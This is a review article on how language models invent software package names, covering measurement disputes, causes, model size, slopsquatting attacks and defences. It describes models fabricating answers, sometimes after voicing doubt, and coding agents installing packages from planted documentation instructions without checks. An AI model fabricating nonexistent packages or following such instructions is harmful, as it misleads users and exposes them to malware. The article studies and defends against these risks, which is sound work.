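Two studies can also classify the same answer differently. If a model lists `json` among the packages for a Python program, a plain search of the registry may mark it as invented, although every Python installation includes it. Djire and colleagues counted their results both ways. The average rate of invented packages for Python was 32.3% when standard-library names counted as invented and 24.7% when they counted as real, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference reached 9.4 points when the models also had to check and revise their own lists.

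The paper's conclusion that previous work overstated Python rates by up to 9.4 points is too strong. That figure comes from the paper's own small models, which were told to reply with only a list of packages. The correction can't be applied to other studies, since GPT-4 Turbo's entire Python rate in 2024 was only 3.59%. In the 2026 replication, where the names came from code, Churilov found no standard-library names among the packages he suspected were invented.

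The count also depends on the date of the registry list. Krishna and colleagues count a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends. If a model's data ends in January, someone registers a package in March, and the model names it in April, this rule treats the name as an invention that happened to match a real package. Churilov would count the same name as real, because the package existed when the model wrote it. The first rule is suited to studying what the model could have known, and the second to studying what would have happened to a user that day.

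Packages that once existed but have since disappeared could be wrongly counted as invented, but they seem to be rare. Spracklen and colleagues found only 133 among 76,489 distinct Python package names they had counted as invented.

Finally, studies that use the same data can average it in different ways. Suppose a model gives three responses. The first names ten packages, eight of them invented; the second names one real package; and the third names none. The mention-level rate is 8/11, or 73%, and the generation-level rate is 1/3, or 33%. A third method averages the share of invented names in each response, which gives (80% + 0% + 0%) / 3 = 27%. Djire and colleagues report both the first and the third. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B in Rust, these are 63.1% and 39.8%. They differ because the model invented most when it wrote long lists.

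### Python and JavaScript change places

In 2024 the models did worse in JavaScript, but all five 2026 models did worse in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 points. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, which are more varied.

Differences in how packages are counted may explain at least part of the reversal. Krishna and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and already found a higher average rate of invented packages in Python (23.1%) than in JavaScript (14.7%). Like the 2026 study, theirs took package names from import statements, while the 2024 baseline took them mostly from lists. Which language has the higher rate may therefore depend more on where the names come from than on the age of the models.

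Import statements are also more likely to mislead in Python. The table of 1,157 import names doesn't cover every package, so a correct but unusual import still counts as an invention. Churilov acknowledges this and expects it to affect mainly names that few models produce. Nobody has checked the names missing from the table by hand to see how much of the gap would remain.

The difference between the two prompt sources also reversed. In 2024, nearly all models had higher rates on Stack Overflow questions than on tasks written by a model, but in 2026 all five had lower rates on the Stack Overflow questions. One possible explanation is that the 2024 method forced models to name packages for questions that didn't need any, but neither study tested this.

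### How far to trust the 2026 figures

A single researcher did the replication and paid for most of it himself. The first three versions contained errors that a second person might have caught, and some of their numbers can't be derived even from the stored data. But the November version lists each correction with its cause, and he set his rules down in writing before he consulted the live registries, though the record of when he did so comes from his own computer.

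The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. This would make the rates too low, and there were no fresh prompts to test for it. GPT-5.4-mini also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, to save money. During the same period, some replies from DeepSeek's service named the model as V4 Flash, so some of the responses listed under V3.2 may not be from V3.2.

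None of the five is a flagship model of autumn 2026, and all five answered from memory, without being able to search a registry. A coding agent with search may do much better.

Anyone who uses such an agent can run the procedure on it. The five-model study cost an estimated $1,160 in fees, or about half a cent per response, although testing an agent would cost more. A small test is enough to estimate the rate roughly but not to rank models. If 25 of 1,000 responses contain an invented package, the rate is 2.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 3.7%. For all five models in the table, the share of all responses that contain an invented package falls within that range.

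## Why models invent names, and whether larger models stop

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for Python packages that work with tools from ECMWF, a European weather centre, the model listed two that exist, `cffi` and `iris`, and two that don't exist in Python, `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`. `ecmwfr` is a package for R, another programming language. `pyeawr` starts with "py", as many Python packages do, but the rest of the name has no apparent source.

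A model may invent names by combining familiar parts or by mixing up different kinds of name. It may also have seen the right packages too rarely to remember them, or have learned in training to give any answer rather than none. If missing knowledge is the main cause, a larger model should help, because it can remember more.

### Names built from familiar parts

Krishna and colleagues give the invented package `securehashlib` as an example of the problem. Its name adds "secure" to the front of `hashlib`, a real module in Python's standard library. A model that writes token by token can easily compose such a name.

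If models compose names this way, some of the names should be real by luck, and more often in a registry where more names are taken. In January 2025, npm (JavaScript) had about 3.4 million packages, PyPI (Python) 605,000 and crates.io (Rust) 170,000. The average rates of invented names that Krishna and colleagues measured ran in the opposite order, lowest for JavaScript and highest for Rust (24.7%). This fits the explanation, but it covers only three languages, and models may simply know more JavaScript packages because the language is so widely used.

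*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* examined the names that models invent for crates, as Rust packages are called. After excluding module names, it found that 86% of mentions of invented crates were within five edits of a real crate's name, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character. Of the invented names that appeared more than ten times, 38.9% were familiar from another language or platform, such as `winuser` from Windows.

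A small edit distance doesn't prove that an invented name is a misspelling of a real one. The invented name `myenum` in one of the pairs is one letter away from the real crate `tyenum`, probably by coincidence. Among 170,000 crates, many short strings will be close to a real name, and the study doesn't compare the invented names with random ones. It also cites the 2024 study of Python and JavaScript, where nearly half of the invented names were six or more edits from any real package, too far for most of them to be slips of a letter or two.

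### Modules mistaken for packages

The Rust study attributes 45.47% of the invented crates it found to a different mistake, treating a module as a crate. The most frequent example was `thread`, a module in Rust's standard library. Python uses the same import syntax for modules and packages, and the study suggests that models apply this convention to Rust. The mistake was fairly consistent, since several models shared 55% of the module names but only 25% of the other invented names.

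Some of these cases are probably correct code. The study's software treated the word before `::` as a possible crate. A Rust program can correctly declare `use std::thread;` and then call `thread::spawn`, but the published extraction rules would count `thread` in the call as an invented crate. Other frequent "crates", such as `tu32`, `thashset` and `ttcplistener`, are ordinary Rust types with a stray t in front, perhaps left over from `\t`, the usual notation for a tab. `httpresponse` and `genericarray` look like the types `HttpResponse` and `GenericArray` in lower case.

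The confusion does occur, as in an install command for `PIL` instead of `Pillow`. But the Rust figures don't reliably show how common it is, and they also weaken the study's finding about model size, discussed below.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would make false statements even if its training text contained none. They start from a yes-or-no question: is this statement valid? Any language model can serve as a judge, because it gives every text a probability, and one can count texts above some threshold as valid. The test mixes true statements and random false ones half and half. If the model often misjudges them, it must also produce errors when it writes:

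error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate on the yes-or-no question

This assumes that there are many more wrong answers than right ones, and that the model is *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities roughly match how often things are true. Ordinary training on text pushes a model towards calibration.

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. For these, the theory predicts a minimum error rate from the share of training facts that appear exactly once, called the *singleton rate*. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a sample are each the only one of their species in it, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

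The theorem, which extends an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), subtracts some corrections. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / W − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − miscalibration,

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The third term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million, so the bound says little about small collections of facts.

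An obscure package that the training text mentions once is like an obscure person's birthday, with two differences. A model can sometimes guess a package's name from naming conventions, and it may not need to know the rare package if others do the same job. The theorem doesn't predict how often models will invent package names.

The available evidence fits the idea only loosely. In the tests by Djire and colleagues, the eight models' rates average 22% for Python, 23% for JavaScript, 35% for Ruby and 38% for Rust. One large collection of public code holds about 40 gigabytes of Rust, 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript. Of these three, Rust has the least code and the highest rate, but JavaScript's rate is no lower than Python's even though it has two and a half times as much code. Rust's registry also has fewer names that a guess could match by chance, so its high rate fits the composition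 theory equally well.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

A model could avoid all these errors by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a real program. The exception, WildBench, may give partial credit for "I don't know".

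They propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and taking off t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, the penalty is one point. A model that is 30% sure of a package name would expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points from guessing and should say it doesn't know. The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), has the argument in its title.

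OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations affect models indirectly, because developers train for higher scores. Human ratings may have a similar effect, since raters often prefer confident answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

When code is scored by tests, an invented function usually fails and scores zero, so the scoring favours models that produce the real name. But a refusal also scores zero, so the scoring gives a model no incentive to refuse rather than invent a name.

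Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that later training can matter a lot. They tested three models built on Llama 3.1, all with 70 billion parameters, so size can't explain the differences between them. Averaged over three languages, 22.8% of responses from the version listed simply as Llama 3.1 70B contained an invented package, compared with 12.8% for a version by Abacus.AI and 1.8% for one by NVIDIA. Three of the paper's four authors work at NVIDIA, though the test was automatic. The paper doesn't show which part of the training made the difference, or whether the best version simply used fewer packages.

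### Requests that nobody can meet

To test whether models stop when they should, Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that nobody can meet. Some mention a library that doesn't exist, such as the Rust crate `serde_ultra`. Others ask for something theoretically impossible, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a stream. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong language, and altered versions of classic problems.

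The researchers also wrote 91 solvable controls, each of which changes one of these requests as little as possible, for example by replacing the invented crate with a real one that does the same job. A model that refused everything would fail the controls. They gave each of the 361 prompts once to each of 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, for a total of 6,137 responses.

The models fabricated an answer to 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They gave a sound answer to the other 15%, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. On the controls, 95% of the responses were correct and only one of 1,547 was a refusal, so the models weren't overcautious.

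The table shows how often models of different sizes fabricated an answer, in percent.

| Parameters | Models | All requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent software | Only npm packages and Rust crates | Misspellings and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 77 | 84 | 88 | 100 | 34 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 51 | 49 | 71 | 90 | 10 |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40 | 32 | 61 | 85 | 13 |

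Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, where the rank correlation between size and fabrication was −0.71. For nonexistent software, the correlation was −0.47, which was not quite significant (p = 0.059). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, accepted every one of the invented npm packages and Rust crates. When a user asked for the nonexistent `dotenv-vault-lite`, the model gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip.

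The table can't show how much of the improvement comes from size, because the size groups also differ in age. All four models in the smallest group date from 2023 or 2024, and all five in the largest from 2025 or 2026. Models of up to 32 billion parameters also ran with their parameters rounded to 4 bits, which can make a model less accurate. Gemma 4, a 2026 model with 31 billion parameters, fabricated 29% of the time, compared with 53% for the larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

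### Two sizes of the same model

The study's cleanest comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which OpenAI trained in the same way. Each fabricated answers to 46% of the impossible requests. The larger model fabricated slightly less often on theory (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent software (80% against 79%).

For each token, these models use only some of their parameters, 3.6 billion in the smaller and 5.1 billion in the larger. The two models therefore differ much more in storage capacity than in computation per token. Remembering package names should depend on storage capacity, so the lack of improvement is more telling.

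Qwen2.5-Coder improved from 69% with 7 billion parameters to 37% with 32 billion. Both versions date from 2024 and ran at 4 bits. However, the paper's tables don't break this pair down by type of request, so the gain may come mostly from theory requests.

### The model that thought for too long

MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, fabricated far less often on planted names than any other model. It fabricated 31% of the time on nonexistent software and 50% on npm packages and Rust crates. It also had the lowest overall fabrication rate, 23%.

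But on 28 of the 361 prompts, including 8 solvable controls, the model gave no answer because it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens while still reasoning. When Dasu and colleagues ran these prompts again with a limit of 131,072 tokens, it finished all but five. An earlier version, MiniMax-M2.7, ran out of tokens on 10 prompts, and when the researchers ran them again, it refused six. An application that treats a missing answer as a technical fault would hide these refusals from the user.

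Models can still invent names after long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, fabricated on 68% of the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which doesn't reason first, did so on 37%. MiniMax-M3 described the nonexistent npm package `@secure-io/sanitize` as a Microsoft product, and on one of the solvable controls it invented methods in Java's standard library.

### How the wording changes the answer

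The researchers put each request into one of ten standard wordings. The models fabricated most often (64%) when the request was for an internal documentation example, and least often (43%) when the user claimed to be learning the language. The rate was 52% when the user mentioned a deadline and 56% when the user mentioned an instruction from a boss. Models seem to check a request less when it sounds like settled, routine work.

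Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves. Adjusting for the type of request did not change the order. The gap between documentation and casual or learner's questions is about 21 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The look of the name made a bigger difference. Models accepted misspelled names of real packages 14% of the time. They accepted invented names with no apparent misspelling 94% of the time for npm packages, 63% for Python packages and 33% for Java functions. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model.

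### Ordinary requests

Most users describe a task and let the model choose the packages, rather than asking for ones that don't exist. Djire and colleagues also tested this, comparing two sizes of the same model in each of three families. The table gives their rates of invented packages in percent, with the smaller model first. For the last two columns, the counts for all four programming languages are added together.

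| Family and parameters | Ordinary requests, share of names | Ordinary requests, average per response | Planted name, share of names | Planted name, after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 39.2 → 20.9 | 21.9 → 20.2 | 81.3 → 73.3 | 84.9 → 74.8 |
| Gemma 3, 1 and 4 billion | 38.2 → 18.4 | 24.2 → 18.1 | 75.2 → 74.6 | 75.9 → 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 and 3 billion | 47.9 → 27.6 | 30.0 → 23.9 | 64.5 → 70.3 | 49.7 → 49.2 |

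On ordinary requests, the larger model's share of invented names was 18 to 20 points lower. This is good evidence that size helps, because the models in each family are closely related. But the gain shrinks to between 2 and 6 points when each response counts equally, apparently because the smaller models invented the most names in their longest lists. The average per response is also imperfect, because it counts a response without any packages as zero. A user who asks for one or two packages will probably benefit by less than 20 points.

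None of the models in this table has more than 7 billion parameters, so it can't show whether very large models invent fewer names than large ones. Other evidence on this is mixed. Krishna and colleagues found that larger models invented less overall, with a correlation of −0.59 between the rate of invention and the logarithm of model size. However, their p-value appears to assume 33 independent measurements, when they tested only 11 models in three languages. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter model (22.8% against 15.2%). Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Churilov's count.

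The Rust study found no effect of size. Six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, had rates between 18.8% and 21.6%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's rate rose slightly, from 18.5% with 16 billion parameters to 21.9% with 236 billion. But if much of what the study counted was correct code or extraction errors, better knowledge of crates would have done little to lower the rate. When Djire and colleagues asked for lists of Rust crates, the rate for Qwen 2.5 fell from 63.1% with 1.5 billion parameters to 33.7% with 3 billion.

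### Why size can help with one kind of request and not the other

The planted names in the table had little to do with size. The larger model did better in one family, about the same in another and worse in the third. The names were inventions that other models had produced earlier. (These rates are an imperfect measure of refusal, because a refusal that names no package doesn't count at all.)

An ordinary coding task tests recall. To write Python code that makes a web request, a model needs to remember one suitable package, such as `requests`, which appears in many programs, but it doesn't need to know which packages don't exist. A larger model remembers more packages, so it has to guess less often.

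Planting a made-up package name in a prompt tests whether the model will refuse to use it. To refuse, the model would have to work out that `dotenv-vault-lite` isn't among more than three million npm packages, and hardly any text would say so. An unfamiliar name may also belong to a real package that is new or little used. If a model recognised 70% of real packages and refused to use any name it didn't recognise, it would reject 30% of the real ones. Theoretically impossible requests are easier to recognise, because textbooks state the main impossibility results and a few of those results cover many requests.

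Even a model that notices the problem may carry on. If d is the chance that it notices and c is the chance that it then complies anyway, the fabrication rate is

(1 − d) + d × c.

Suppose a model detects its uncertainty in 50% of cases (d) and invents a name anyway in 20% of those (c). It then invents names in 60% of all cases, including 10 percentage points from cases where it had detected its uncertainty. More knowledge can raise d but not lower c. To lower c, developers have to train the model to act on the uncertainty it detects.

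### Doubt followed by fabrication

Dasu and colleagues found direct signs of this second problem. In 19% of the fabrications, the output included a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, followed by the code anyway. In 66% there was no sign of doubt, and in 13% the model solved a different task without any mention of the change. The share with a warning was 4% for the two weakest models and 29% for the three best. The researchers think models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. If so, missing knowledge can't be the only cause of invention.

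Doubt seems to be less common for invented names, however. The paper's rounded percentages imply that a warning appeared in about 150 (13%) of some 1,190 fabrications in which the code installed, imported or called something nonexistent. The share was about 25% when the code was real and only a comment or explanation was false. Missing knowledge could therefore still account for most invented names.

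A warning also doesn't prove that the model could distinguish an invented package from a real one, since it might add the same warning to little-known real packages. The paper doesn't report how often this happened on the controls. A model may hold information that it doesn't use, so the absence of a warning doesn't prove that it lacked the information. The labels for the type of behaviour are also the least reliable in the study.

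### Can a model recognise an invented name?

Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's answers and activations both carry information about whether a statement is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises evidence that larger models estimate their own accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. That work concerned general knowledge, and package names may be harder.

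For packages, the closest tests asked models to review their own answers. In the Rust study, the models checked the exact name of each crate and tried again up to three times if they judged it invented. This lowered the rate of invented names by only 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Part of this small drop may have come from another instruction in the same prompt, which was to write out standard-library names in full.

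Djire and colleagues let models revise their lists up to five times. On ordinary requests, the average rate fell from 29.7% to 25.6%, but it fell by just as much without review when the software always chose the most likely token. The effect of review varied widely between models. For Python, it cut Llama 8B's rate from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%.

Review sometimes worked much better on planted names, as the last column of the table shows. Gemma 3 4B's rate fell from 74.6% to 42.6%, while the 1-billion-parameter version didn't improve. The larger Gemma model apparently had some useful information about these names that it applied only when prompted to check them. Both Qwen models also improved, but neither DeepSeek model did.

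Liu and colleagues argue more generally that models have some knowledge of which packages exist but are bad at distinguishing real names from invented ones. Their opening example is weak evidence for this, because a model can know that `iris` exists without knowing that `pyeawr` doesn't. Their experiment is more convincing. In three open models, they made small changes to the parts that most affected the choice between real and invented names, training those parts to favour real ones. On new prompts, the rate of invented packages fell by 65.4%.

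The changes averaged only 731 kilobytes, or about 1.2 bytes for each of PyPI's 605,000 packages, which is far too little to store the names. The edited models must therefore have made better use of information they already contained. They may have learned to recognise doubtful names, or just to stick to a few popular packages. When the models wrote code instead of recommending packages, the rate fell by only 12.8%, so much of what they had learned seems specific to package lists.

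## How to keep invented packages from being installed

An invented package name does little harm while nobody owns it, because the installation fails. Once someone uploads a package under that name, the same command succeeds and fetches whatever they uploaded. Registering such a name to spread malicious code is called *slopsquatting*. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it. The older trick of typosquatting relies on people mistyping a popular package's name. In slopsquatting, the model supplies the wrong name, and it may give the same one to many users.

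Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and Churilov notes that neither registry reviews a newcomer's first uploads. A package can do damage as soon as it is being installed, because npm packages and Python packages that come as source code can include scripts that run during installation. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* explains that Rust's build tool, Cargo, runs a crate's build script while compiling, before anyone starts the program. Mentioning a crate in Rust code isn't enough to download it, though. The crate also has to appear in the project's `Cargo.toml` file, which gives a reviewer one place to look.

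### Two harmless uploads

The best-known test of the danger involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its command-line tool was called `huggingface-cli` but came in the package `huggingface_hub`, so the right command was `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Models repeatedly gave users the command `pip install huggingface-cli` instead, although PyPI had no package by that name. Bar Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, uploaded an empty package under it to see what would happen.

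The reported download counts differ. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, gives 30,000 in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and adds that the cause of the downloads is unclear. Security scanners and mirror sites download new packages automatically, so a download doesn't prove that a person followed a model's advice. Lanyado uploaded a second package with a meaningless name to help estimate how many of the downloads were real.

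According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba had put the wrong command into the installation instructions for its GraphTranslator software. Anyone who followed them would have installed Lanyado's package without asking a model anything.

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes the same kind of spread among coding agents. On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered the npm package name `react-codeshift`, for a package that had never existed. By then, 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to use it. The name blends two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Aikido, the security company Eriksen works for, traced it to a single commit of 47 agent skills (files of instructions for particular tasks) that an LLM had written. People then copied the files, adapted them and translated them into Japanese without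 checking the name.

Eriksen's empty package began to receive downloads, and he reports that some came from agents trying to run it. Both accounts come from the same company, so an independent count of the agents would be useful. But the 237 repositories show that an invented name can persist after the answer in which it first appeared. An agent that reads one of these files copies the name from its context rather than inventing it, as it should with a correct instruction, so a model that invents fewer names would be no safer here.

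*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents followed the installation instructions in a project's documentation without checking the names, sources or versions. They were particularly poor at checking sources, and installed packages from untrusted registries almost every time. The paper also cites a study in which openly stated malicious requests never succeeded against strong defences, but the same content succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when it was placed in documentation.

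### How many invented names get registered

The five models in Churilov's replication had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 42% of the times a model wrote an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models. A blocklist of the 104 names would have caught that 42% in this test, though it would probably catch a smaller share on other prompts.

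Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies produce the same wrong name. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name or the name of a module, and the companies all train their models on similar text. Models also extend naming conventions too far. For example, code for the web framework Ember imports `@ember/service`, so models try to install it, although Ember supplies that module only as part of its main package.

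Nobody can exploit that mistake, because the part before the slash is a *scope*, and only its owner can publish there. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 16 shared npm names. PyPI has its own list of prohibited names, and its security team said 41 names on an earlier, longer version of Churilov's list could still be registered.

Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the files in the remaining 22, so some of those may also contain malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had hosted malware before the test, although the registries had removed the malware.

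Churilov accidentally made his own list of invented names public when he committed it to an open repository on 30 April 2026, one day after privately warning PyPI and Socket. It stayed there until 7 November. He used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. In the main comparison, 0 of 87 published names were registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. Across all names, 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished names were registered, about 1% of each group.

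The test could reliably have detected only a very large effect, a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had tripled the rate to 3%, a group of 104 names would still have had at most one registration about 18% of the time. The list also attracted little attention, with 20 downloads of the archived copy and one public copy of the repository. The test therefore doesn't establish that publishing such names is safe.

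### Looking up the name

The simplest defence is software that looks up every package in the registry before installing it. This takes one quick request per name and blocks every unregistered name, but it fails once somebody registers the name. A lookup of `react-codeshift` would have raised an alarm on 13 January 2026 but not on 15 January, because the name had been registered by then. Attackers have the most reason to register the invented names that users are most likely to receive.

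The lookup also has to query the registry for the language in use. *Slopsquatting* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a finding that 8.7% of invented Python package names belong to real JavaScript packages on npm. A check that accepts names found on either PyPI or npm would pass all of them.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that takes package names from the model's code, matches import names to the packages that supply them, and classifies each package by its metadata, the information that the registry publishes about it. If a name looks invented, the agent asks the model again, with more randomness each time (temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2). If that fails, it hands the task to another model.

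Raising the temperature makes a different answer more likely, but it can also lead to more invented names, as earlier work on Python and JavaScript often found. Switching to the second model sooner might work better. The agent also ignores install commands outside code blocks, which a reader could still copy.

Checking when a package was first released can catch some fakes that a plain lookup misses. In their work on model editing, Liu and colleagues count a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, much as Krishna and colleagues do. Used as a defence, this rule would catch fakes that attackers register after the model's training. It would miss older fakes, such as a package that an attacker registered before the cutoff under a name invented by an earlier model. It would also reject real packages that are newer than the cutoff, which an agent might find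 in recent documentation, so a person would have to review those.

Comparing names with those of real packages can also help. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are a single edit away from the name of a registered package, and these account for 58% of the mentions. However, this check raises many false alarms, because many real packages also have names that differ by one character.

### Letting the model write only registered names

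Constrained decoding can prevent a model from writing an unregistered package name. It suits packages better than functions, because no variable types are involved and the registry publishes a complete list of names. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *PackMonitor*. Only when the model starts to write a package name in an install command does the system block every token that can't lead to a name on the list.

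PackMonitor allows a space or a new line only after a complete name. PyPI has more than 700,000 packages, so the researchers convert the list once into a structure that is fast to search, and then reuse it.

PackMonitor reduced the rate of invented packages to zero for all five models and on both sets of prompts. This follows from its design, which lets a model write only package names from the list. The more useful findings are that it added only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response and didn't lower the models' scores on the HumanEval programming problems.

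A list copied from PyPI also contains every invented name that somebody has registered. In the months after Lanyado's upload, it would have included `huggingface-cli`, and PackMonitor would have allowed the command. As with functions, blocking an invented name can also push the model towards a real package that does something else. PackMonitor doesn't restrict names in import lines or ordinary text. It also needs control over the choice of each token, so people who use a commercial model through its provider can't add it.

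A team could limit constrained decoding to a short list of approved packages instead of the full registry, which would exclude fake packages that someone has registered. The team could also enforce that list at installation, which would cover commands that an agent copies from a file as well. With that check in place, the main advantage of constrained decoding is that the model is more likely to produce a command that works on the first try.

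### Retrieval and self-checking

Djire and colleagues compared several defences that need fewer resources on their eight small models. The table shows the average percentage of names that were invented when the models listed packages for ordinary tasks. With retrieval, the prompt included the five registry entries that best matched the task.

| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four |
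|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 38.2 | 29.7 |
| Always the most likely token | 19.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 25.6 |
| Self-review | 19.0 | 18.1 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 25.6 |
| Retrieval | 11.5 | 36.1 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 18.1 |

Retrieval had the best average result but raised the rate of invented packages in JavaScript for seven of the eight models. Djire and colleagues write that it never raised the rate in the other languages, but their results include a small rise for Mistral 7B in Rust, from 18.6% to 20.8%. They think the npm index or the search settings may have caused the JavaScript increase. Names copied from the prompt would count as invented only if they were missing from the list used for scoring, so either the index contained such names or the models invented more names of their own. The paper doesn't determine which. Anyone who adds retrieval should therefore measure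 the rate before and after, separately for each language.

The large gain in Rust is hard to reconcile with *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*. That study also retrieved five crates per task, from the 10,000 most downloaded, and added a list of standard-library modules that models often mistake for crates. The rate fell by 1.9 points for one model and 1.0 for another, and rose by 0.3 for the third.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model that has to list packages can copy the retrieved names, whereas a model that has to write a program also uses many names that no search has returned. The Rust study also counted some correct code as invented crates, and retrieval can't improve code that is already correct. The study's task is closer to a coding agent's usual work, but its measurements are less reliable. Djire and colleagues tested self-review, but not retrieval, on complete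 programs. Self-review increased the number of both invented and real packages.

These defences give little protection when the user's prompt asks for a nonexistent package. In that case, the average rate was 73% without any defence, 59% with retrieval and 60% with self-review. Always choosing the most likely token made little difference in most cases, because the prompt makes the false name likely.

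These defences take little work to add, and a team that already uses retrieval for documentation may as well include package names. But they only change how often the package installer receives an invented name. Even with the best average in the table, nearly one name in five is still invented, although larger models would start from a much lower rate.

### Changing the model itself

Further training can reduce how often a model invents packages. According to the PackMonitor paper by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning in the 2024 baseline study brought the rate as low as 2.66% for some models, but also made their code significantly worse.

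The model-editing method of Liu and colleagues did much less damage. The share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt changed by between −1.4 and +0.6 percentage points. In install commands, the edits reduced the share of invented names by 34.0%, from 33% to 22%. This reduction was smaller than in package lists but larger than in code. The researchers chose prompts that had often led to invented names, so these rates of invention are higher than in ordinary use.

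A low rate of invented packages can be misleading. In the same study, Llama 3.1 wrote no invented packages in its install commands after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, but it also stopped recommending any real ones. Evaluations of such methods should therefore also report how many answers still contain a real package.

Spracklen, who led the 2024 baseline study, later worked with three colleagues on *unlearning*, which trains a model to stop producing certain outputs. Their method, described in *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), repeatedly alters prompts to make the model invent new package names, then trains it to avoid those names without affecting the neighbouring tokens. It reduced the rate of invented packages by 88% while preserving performance on coding benchmarks. If the result holds for other models, it is the best so far for a method that changes the model.

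The method uses the registry to tell real names from invented ones. If an attacker registers an invented name before training, the software labels it as valid, and the model can keep recommending it. The researchers acknowledge this risk, which they call oracle poisoning. Churilov's figures suggest it is rare, since people had registered only about 1% of invented names within six months. But an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often, so the 1% average may understate the risk. Checking names against a copy of the registry from before the model's knowledge cutoff would remove most of the risk.

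### A checking order for teams that use agents

An agent can write an invented package name into a program and install that package seconds later with its next command. Vaughan points out that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, can install packages without asking when a user chooses permissive settings. An agent could also search the registry and correct itself, but no academic study seems to have measured how often agents with search still install invented packages. An agent may also not use its search tool, as with the model that never searched when completing PyTorch calls.

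*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that models that had installed a malicious package without comment could often recognise the problem when asked. A short security prompt, together with a fixed program that checked the name, source and version before every installation, closed most of the gap between recognising the problem and acting on it. The program is probably more dependable than the prompt, because it runs whether or not the agent suspects a problem.

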